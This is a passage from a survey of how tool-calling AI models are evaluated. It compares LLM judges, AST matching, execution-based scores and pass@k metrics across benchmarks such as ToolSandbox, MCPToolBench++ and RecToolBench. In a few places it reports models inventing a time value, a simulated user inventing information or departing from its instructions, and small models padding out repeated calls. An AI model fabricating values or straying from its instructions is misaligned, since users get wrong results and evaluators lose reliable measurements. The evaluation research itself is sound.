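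The program used as the standard also makes mistakes. It compares the order of calls position by position, so swapping the first two calls in a three-call sequence lowers the order score to 0.33, even if the calls are independent and the result would be the same. A judge that correctly accepts the swap therefore gets a lower alignment score. Annotators accepted 92.7% of the program's scores on 120 hard tasks, but only 82.5% of its scores for arguments, mostly because it penalised extra arguments that the tool allows. When measured against the annotators' corrected scores, QwQ-32B's alignment on those tasks fell from 82.9% to 74.3%, and GPT-OSS-120B came closest to human judgement, at 79.4%.

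The program also checks only the names of arguments, not their values. Run B's booking for 20:00 would get full marks because `book_table` received a restaurant, a party size and a time. AgentJudgeBench therefore can't show whether judges catch wrong argument values, one of the most common errors in tool use.

### Can a judge tell a right value from a wrong one?

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judges Follow the Reference*. Their seven judges are two scoring models (CLM and Jev), which return only a probability, and five open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each judge reads the conversation and one proposed argument value, then estimates how likely the value is to be correct. In multi-step tasks, the judge is given only the last few steps, with each tool result cut to 1,000 characters.

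In one example, a user wants to rent a car in Perth, and the tested model searches for cars and correctly copies a vehicle's ID into its next call. But the ID first appears at character 2,946 of the search result, after the point where the text is cut off for the judges, and all four judges shown in the example rejected the call. The same could happen to run C. If `find_slots` returned a long list with slot 14 near the end, the judge wouldn't see that entry, and the model would appear to have made up the slot number.

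To compare the judges fairly, Ma and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source was hidden than when it was visible. Even the largest judge, with 27 billion parameters, had a gap of 57 points.

Judges also make mistakes when no text is missing. FC-RewardBench has single requests with nothing cut, yet the judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than values visible in the conversation. For example, if `book_table` had an optional `area` argument with the default "indoors", a judge might reject `area="indoors"` because the user never mentioned it, even though the tool's description gives that default.

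The opposite error, accepting a bad call, is worse for anyone who relies on a judge to stop such calls. In 257 constructed test cases, a search result contained the correct value and several wrong ones. Each case had two versions, one in which the judge could see the correct value and one in which the result was cut off before it, leaving a wrong value visible. Judges were measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. Across the four judges tested, AUROC was 92% to 99.9% when the correct value was visible and 40% to 49% when it was cut off. It was 27% to 40% when the comparison included only the visible wrong value, so the judges usually scored that value above the correct one.

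Showing a judge more text can also lead it to accept wrong values. The researchers took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the earlier history and added the surrounding passages to the judge's input. Three of the four judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the largest judge accepted 2.

One remedy, DEREF, has a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value. This model writes down what the value should be and where it comes from, and the judge reads the note alongside its usual input. On ComplexFuncBench, DEREF raised the 27-billion-parameter judge's AUROC from 78.9% to 95.1%. When the judge read the full history itself, its AUROC was 85.5%. DEREF improved all four judges on all three benchmarks.

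The judges then depended on the note being right. When Ma and colleagues replaced the note's correct value with a wrong one, the judges accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points, on two of the benchmarks. Ma and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which may be harder to mislead, although AgentJudgeBench found that references could make those models worse judges too.

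*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studied judges of texts rather than tool calls, found that a reference answer helps a judge when only one answer is acceptable and harms its judgment when many are. On 500 pairs, a judge given the reference answer had a balanced accuracy of 0.919, against 0.645 with neither the answer nor background information. Part of the gain came from correct answers that repeated the reference, which are easy to accept. With summaries, which can be written in many ways, a reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as wrong. If the same holds for tool calls, a reference for the party size at Roma should help a judge, because only 2 is correct. A reference for the whole route might lead it to fail run C for using `reserve_slot` instead of `book_table`.

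### Replace the judge or measure it?

One alternative to a language model judge is a program that checks each attempt for milestones and for forbidden events, called minefields. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *ToolSandbox*, objecting that ToolEval relies solely on a language model, which "raises questions to its reliability and interpretability". One task needs the current time, but no tool provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a function that calculates time differences. That call was a minefield, so the whole attempt scored zero. A developer can see exactly which event caused the failure, and the same attempt always gets the same score.

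Writing and testing milestones takes human labour. Two experts produced all of ToolSandbox's scenarios, with one writing each scenario and the other playing the agent to test its milestones. Free text is also hard to check, so a milestone for sending a text message requires the exact phone number but only a loose match to the expected words. The test still uses a language model, GPT-4o, to play the user, and it invented information or departed from its instructions in about 8% of conversations.

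Verma and colleagues instead argue for keeping judges and measuring their errors. Most developers have no verified list of correct calls for their users' requests, so a program can't check the model's calls against one. They advise against relying on a single judge and suggest combining judges with programmatic scores and human review.

Comparing one judge with another isn't enough to show that either is reliable. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) had models from Google and Alibaba score the same 384 records. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.79 for tool calling but only 0.42 for the coherence of the conversation. The low correlation suggests that at least one judge is unreliable on coherence, while the high one is weaker evidence that both are reliable on tool calling, because judges can share a mistake. In AgentJudgeBench, pairs drawn from six judges gave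 the same score 92.6% of the time on average without a reference and 79.1% with one. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a prompt that pushed all the judges towards full marks.

*MM-ToolSandBox*, Apple's successor to Lu and colleagues' ToolSandbox, goes back to using a judge for its main success rate and uses a program to score the final state separately. Claude 4.5 Opus leads GPT-5.4 by 48.8% to 41.5% on the judge's success rate, but GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead on the state score, 0.865 to 0.848. The judge fails an attempt for any of five faults, such as a wrong name or an unwanted extra action, while the program gives partial credit for each correct field.

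## Do matching scores predict what happens when the call is run?

Matching scores only roughly predict what happens when the call is run. They usually separate strong models from weak ones, and they stay close to execution results when the tools are reliable. They predict much less when several tools can do the same job, when some of those tools often fail, or when a task needs many calls. Running a call isn't a perfect test either, because a wrong call can run without an error and can even return the right result.

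### The same requests, matched and run

Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MCPToolBench++*, scored five models by matching and by execution on 1,509 requests for MCP tools in six areas. The AST score compares the model's calls with reference calls, as on the Berkeley leaderboard. Pass@1 is the share of calls that succeed when the benchmark runs them, which requires correct arguments, no error, and a non-empty result that agrees with the expected one. Fan and colleagues ran each call five times so that one lost connection wouldn't decide a score.

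The models date from 2025 and are no longer current. The two scores disagreed most visibly on search and map tools.

| Model (2025) | Search, AST | Search, Pass@1 | Maps, AST | Maps, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.732 | 0.368 | 0.609 | 0.201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.728 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.718 | 0.523 | 0.783 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-max | 0.628 | 0.460 | 0.737 | 0.227 |
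| GPT-4o | 0.520 | 0.472 | 0.612 | 0.362 |

On search, Kimi-K2 had the best AST score and the worst Pass@1. Its AST score differs from Claude's by less than one of the 181 requests, but Claude passed about 46 more requests. On maps, Qwen3-coder matched the reference on about 85 more of the 500 requests than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o passed about 28 more.

The two scores agree much better in other areas. The next table ranks the five models by each score and gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is negative if the rankings tend to reverse. With only five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

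| Area | Requests | AST scores | Pass@1 scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 241 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.9 |
| Browser | 187 | 0.65–0.89 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.9 |
| Payments | 310 | 0.67–0.81 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.7 |
| Maps | 500 | 0.58–0.78 | 0.20–0.36 | 0.3 |
| Search | 181 | 0.52–0.73 | 0.37–0.62 | −0.1 |
| Finance | 90 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.23–0.29 | −0.2 |

File tools work on the tester's own computer, so little can go wrong once the call is right, and both scores are high. With browser tools, the models kept almost the same order, but their scores fell sharply. For these tools, Fan and colleagues list errors such as a missing browser program, lost sessions and folders that didn't exist. A missing program affects every model alike, so it lowers all the scores without changing the ranking much.

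Fan and colleagues attribute the search results to the models' choices among interchangeable tools. Google's search tool succeeded more often than rivals such as Tavily's, and Claude picked it more often than the other models did. Two models can therefore have nearly equal AST scores and very different results. But a strict AST check would reject Google's tool wherever the reference names Tavily's, so the explanation holds only if the references allowed several tools or Claude and Kimi-K2 matched them on different requests.

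It's debatable whether Claude deserves credit for this choice. If the tools' descriptions didn't show which one was reliable, it may have been a lucky habit. A user would still benefit from the habit, and an AST score can't detect it.

The same explanation could apply to maps, where the models could choose between similar services from Google, Amap and Baidu, but not to finance, which had only one tool. The best and worst AST scores in finance are about three requests apart, so the ranking is mostly noise and the correlation of −0.2 means little.

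Fan and colleagues also found that a call's status code doesn't always show whether the call succeeded. A server may return code 200, which normally means success, with a message saying that the address lookup failed. A program that checks only the code would count this as a success, so they had a language model read the responses.

Multi-step requests also have the problem seen in run C. To plan a route, some models passed two addresses to one tool, while others first converted the addresses to coordinates and made three calls. The benchmark's score for multi-step requests compares the last calls in each chain, so extra earlier calls don't lower it, but the last call still contains addresses in one case and coordinates in the other.

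### Offline and live scores on ToolBench

In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models on ToolBench both with and without running its APIs. They had built α-UMi, a system in which one small model plans, another writes the calls and a third writes the final answer. They added the offline test because broken APIs made live comparisons unfair.

The offline test compares the model's output at each step with a stored solution. Plan accuracy is how often the model matches the stored solution's choice to call a tool, answer or give up. Shen and colleagues also report argument F1 and ROUGE-L. The live test uses ToolBench's pass rate and win rate. The table gives the offline scores for tools that appeared in ToolBench's training data, and the live scores with DFSDT. All the models are now outdated.

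| System | Plan accuracy | Argument F1 | ROUGE-L | Live pass rate | Live win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-UMi (7B) | 88.9 | 52.2 | 43.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT | 83.3 | 45.6 | 23.1 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 | 80.3 | 48.7 | 28.7 | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| ToolLLaMA | 77.0 | 42.0 | 15.3 | 66.7 | 60.0 |

GPT-4 scores three points below ChatGPT on plan accuracy but six points above it on both live scores, probably because ChatGPT wrote the stored solutions. If ChatGPT made another call at a step where GPT-4 already had enough information to answer, plan accuracy counts GPT-4's choice to answer as an error.

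α-UMi had the opposite advantage, since Shen and colleagues trained it on solutions of the same kind. It beat GPT-4 on all three offline scores, by 14.5 points on ROUGE-L. Live, the two had almost the same pass rate, and GPT-4 had the better win rate. The offline scores were right that α-UMi was better than ToolLLaMA, but they greatly overstated its standing against GPT-4.

Argument F1 was the best predictor. It ranked the four systems in the same order as the live win rate did, except that it swapped α-UMi and GPT-4 at the top. But four systems are too few to prove much.

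The live figures also have problems. Shen and colleagues print an average pass rate of 60.7 for ToolLLaMA, but the six group scores beside it average 66.7, the figure used in the table. α-UMi's lead over ToolLLaMA is therefore about 4 points, not the 10 they report. The older models' live scores are identical to those Qin and colleagues published in 2023. Shen and colleagues probably copied them, in which case the APIs were in a different condition when α-UMi was tested than when the older models were.

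An offline test also can't show whether a model recovers when a tool fails, because a stored solution contains only the responses that ChatGPT happened to get. In one live example, α-UMi called a broken YouTube search API, and its planner prompted the model that writes the calls to try another, which worked.

Shen and colleagues used a second benchmark, ToolAlpaca, where GPT-4 judges the process and the final answer separately. α-UMi and GPT-4 both scored 41 for process, but α-UMi scored 35 for its answers and GPT-4 scored 44. GPT-4 may have favoured its own answers, but the result fits the pattern that a sensible series of calls does not guarantee a correct answer.

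### AST and executed scores on the Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley leaderboard published an AST score and an executed score for every model until it retired its executable categories in 2025. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), which introduced an IBM tool-calling model, reproduces both scores for the top 15 models as of 25 June 2024. Six of these models show the range, with ranks out of 15.

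| Model (2024) | AST score | AST rank | Executed score | Executed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 1 | 89.5 | 1 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 89.4 | 3 | 81.6 | 7 |
| Granite-20B | 84.1 | 8 | 86.5 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 83.8 | 9 | 73.5 | 14 |
| Command R+ | 83.6 | 10 | 86.7 | 3 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 61.1 | 15 | 80.0 | 9 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between AST and executed scores is 0.70. The same two models lead both lists, so AST matching identified the best models of the time. It predicted executed scores poorly in the middle of the ranking, where Mistral Medium and Command R+ differ by 0.2 points on AST matching but by 13 points when the calls are run.

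Some of this gap comes from the requests and web services used, not from how the leaderboard scored the calls. The two scores came from different sets of requests, so a model could do better on one set because the questions suited it. The executed score also included calls to real web services, where the Granite researchers saw "significant brittleness" because services were unavailable or limited the number of calls. Five of the 15 models had a higher executed score than AST score, and ten had a lower one.

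*ChatGLM* (2024), which describes a family of Chinese models, also compares models on the same leaderboard. The executed score rose smoothly as the GLM models got larger, but overall accuracy didn't, and a nine-billion-parameter model beat the larger GLM-4-Air on accuracy. Large and small models may learn the expected format equally well, while getting the right result from a real service depends more on general knowledge. This is a guess, since the comparison covers only a few models.

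A high AST score also may not carry over to other benchmarks. Gorilla OpenFunctions ranked third on AST matching, but its F1 for function names was only 0.12 on the part of API-Bank where the model has to search for its tools. The Granite researchers point out that Gorilla's developers had trained it on data similar to the leaderboard's test requests. The researchers were comparing it with their own model, so they had a reason to look for such weaknesses, but 0.12 is still very low.

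The scores of Hermes-2-Pro, a small open model, varied even more. Its F1 for function names was 0.93 at API-Bank's easiest level and 0.00 on the requests from Qin and colleagues' ToolBench. A model that names tools so well on one benchmark is unlikely to get every name wrong on another, so the zero probably reflects a mismatch of formats.

### Calls that run and are still wrong

Matching is uneven, but running every call and counting the ones that work isn't enough either, because a call can run without error and still be useless. *RecToolBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,288 vague requests for recommendations. In a typical request, the user half remembers the brand of a camera accessory and isn't sure about the price. The model has to turn this into exact arguments for tools that search products, local businesses or other places.

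Execution success in RecToolBench is the share of calls that finish without an error and return something. A language model judges separately whether the argument values suit the request. The hit ratio shows how often the item that the user was supposed to get appears in the results. On tasks that need several independent calls, the scores were:

| Model | Execution success | Suitable arguments | Tool selection F1 | Hit ratio |
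|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 68.5% | 52.7% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.0% | 43.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6% | 82.1% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 85.9% | 37.1% | 55.6% |

A developer might choose a very small model such as Llama 3.2 3B to save money. About 95% of its calls ran, so a test that counted only execution errors would rate it almost as highly as GPT-5.4. But its arguments were poor, and it found the right item less than half as often as GPT-5.4. It also averaged 37.7 calls per task, while the reference solutions needed 3.3. Many of the small models' calls repeated earlier ones or contained wrong values, which kept the execution rate high without helping the user.

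The matching score in this table, tool selection F1, is no better a predictor. It compares the set of tools the model used with the set in the reference. Gemini has the lowest F1 but the highest hit ratio, while Qwen2.5 7B has the highest F1 but a much lower hit ratio than any commercial model. According to Chen and colleagues, the commercial models called extra tools, such as one that fetches an item's details, to gather more evidence. This helped them find the item but made their calls match the reference less closely.

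Format checks can also be too strict. Only 86.7% of Gemini's calls followed the tools' formal descriptions exactly, but all of its calls ran because the servers accepted small deviations.

The gap between running and succeeding was widest on the hardest tasks, which mix parallel and dependent calls. At least 99.6% of the calls from each of the three commercial models ran, but their hit ratios were between 39% and 54%. The hit ratio is imperfect too, because it accepts only one target item when a shopper might be happy with another, so it may somewhat understate how helpful the models were.

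A stricter test compares the returned result with the expected one. This rejects most of the bad calls in RecToolBench and also accepts correct calls that the reference doesn't contain. For example, in the Berkeley leaderboard's dice question from earlier, the reference call computes the probability of 5 successes in 20 rolls with a 60% chance each, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model could instead compute the probability of 15 failures with a 40% chance each, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)`. The two calls share only one argument value, but they describe the same event and return the same number, about 0.0013. AST matching would reject the second call, while comparing results would correctly accept it.

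A small change to the question produces the opposite error. If the chance of a six were 50%, the probabilities of exactly 5 and exactly 15 sixes in 20 rolls would both be about 0.0148. A model that confused sixes with other rolls and passed `k=15` would get the right number by luck. Comparing results would miss this mistake, which AST matching would catch.

Researchers who build systems that turn questions into SQL queries have long known this problem. Suppose the question is "Which customers are over 18?" and the system writes a query for customers who are 18 or over. If no customer in the database is exactly 18, the wrong query returns the same list as the correct one. Some researchers therefore run both queries on a test suite of many databases with different contents instead of just one. A wrong query is much less likely to match the correct one on all of them.

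The same idea works for tools whose data the tester controls. A sandbox could run a restaurant search on several sets of restaurants, and a call that left out the party size would eventually return a table that was too small. The idea works badly for live services such as weather, because the tester can't change the data they return.

Tests help only if they check what the user wants. In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (2026), language models wrote programs for 30 data-processing tasks. The programs passed their tests on 22 tasks when the models had one try, on 29 when they could use the test results to revise, and on all 30 with an additional review of the plan. None of the 90 attempts matched the reference result, but the programs met 77% to 81% of the individual requirements on average, which suggests that the comparison with the reference was very strict. Still, revising raised the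 number of tasks on which the programs passed their tests by about a third, but the average share of requirements met by only a few percentage points.

In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of programs that translate code, text similarity failed to predict whether the translated program worked. Running the program wasn't enough to show that it worked either, since in one setting 264 of the 1,024 programs translated by a language model ran but produced the wrong output.

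Running the code is still necessary, because people are bad at predicting what will run. In *SCCGBench* (2026), which tests code that calls web services, annotators asked whether the code would run were right about 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05, which is close to guessing. They mostly agreed with each other, so they were making the same mistakes, usually by trusting code that looked right. When they were asked instead about three specific elements of the code, the kappa between their answers and the automatic check was 0.90.

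### Counting calls, tasks and attempts

Two scores can also differ because one is calculated per call and the other per task. If each call is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task that needs *n* calls succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per call | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
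| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A model with 95% accuracy per call would therefore complete about 60% of ten-call tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per call. A small lead on single calls can become a large one on long tasks. Models with 95% and 99% accuracy per call are four points apart on one call and about thirty points apart on ten.

Real calls aren't independent, and this can greatly change how many tasks succeed. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of ten calls each and gets 50 of the 1,000 calls wrong, so its accuracy per call is 95%. If each error falls in a different task, 50 tasks fail. If all the errors fall in the same five tasks, only those five fail. Errors tend to cluster when one wrong value spoils the calls that depend on it. A model may also notice an error message and retry, so a wrong call doesn't always fail the task. Accuracy per call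 isn't enough to tell which of these situations applies.

Task completion also depends on how many calls a model makes. If each call succeeds or fails independently, a model with 97% accuracy per call that makes ten calls per task would complete about 74% of its tasks. A model with 95% accuracy that needs only five calls for the same tasks would complete about 77%. The first model would rank higher on per-call accuracy and the second on task completion.

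Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) defines pass@k in the usual way, as the share of tasks with at least one success in *k* attempts. A much harsher score, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

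pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With the 60% success rate from the ten-call example, the two scores move apart quickly.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% |
| 5 | 99% | 8% |

The same model could score 99% on pass@k and 8% on pass^k. Pass@k makes sense when a person or program can check several attempts and keep the best, as with draft code. Pass^k is closer to what a restaurant needs from a booking assistant, which should work for every customer. ToolBench's DFSDT is generous in a similar but milder way to pass@k, because it explores several paths per attempt.

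These formulas also assume that every task is equally hard. If a model always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same average success rate, but its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. Distinguishing the two models requires running each task more than once.

Measured scores usually lie between these extremes. SCCGBench reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a pass@1 of 0.56%, a pass@3 of 1.06% and a pass@5 of 1.31%. If its attempts had been independent and its tasks equally hard, pass@3 and pass@5 would have been about 1.7% and 2.8%. The measured scores were lower, probably because the model's few successes tended to be on the same tasks.

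### Four runs, four verdicts

The earlier Roma runs show where each kind of disagreement comes from. Run A produced the right booking and a freely worded reply, run B produced a booking an hour late, run C reached the right booking in a different way, and run D ended with an apology for an outage.

| Run | ROUGE-L | AST matching | ToolBench's pass rule | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
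| B | 0.91 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | 1.00 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D | 0.11 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Average | 0.53 | 50% | 75% | 50% |

AST matching and the final-state check agree on runs A and B but give opposite verdicts on runs C and D. The two disagreements cancel out, so the measures have the same average and would look equivalent on a leaderboard.

ROUGE-L disagrees with the other three on runs A and B because it is the only one that depends on the exact wording of the reply.

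In run C, the model fails only on AST matching, because that is the only measure that requires particular tools. This is also the most likely reason for Gemini's low F1 and high hit ratio in RecToolBench.

Of the three pass-or-fail measures, only the final-state check fails run D for the missing booking. AST matching passes the run because the call is correct, and ToolBench's judge passes it for the model's effort and honest apology. If the model had mistakenly asked for 8 pm while the service was down, AST matching would have failed the run, but ToolBench's judge could still have passed it because the error and the apology would have been the same.
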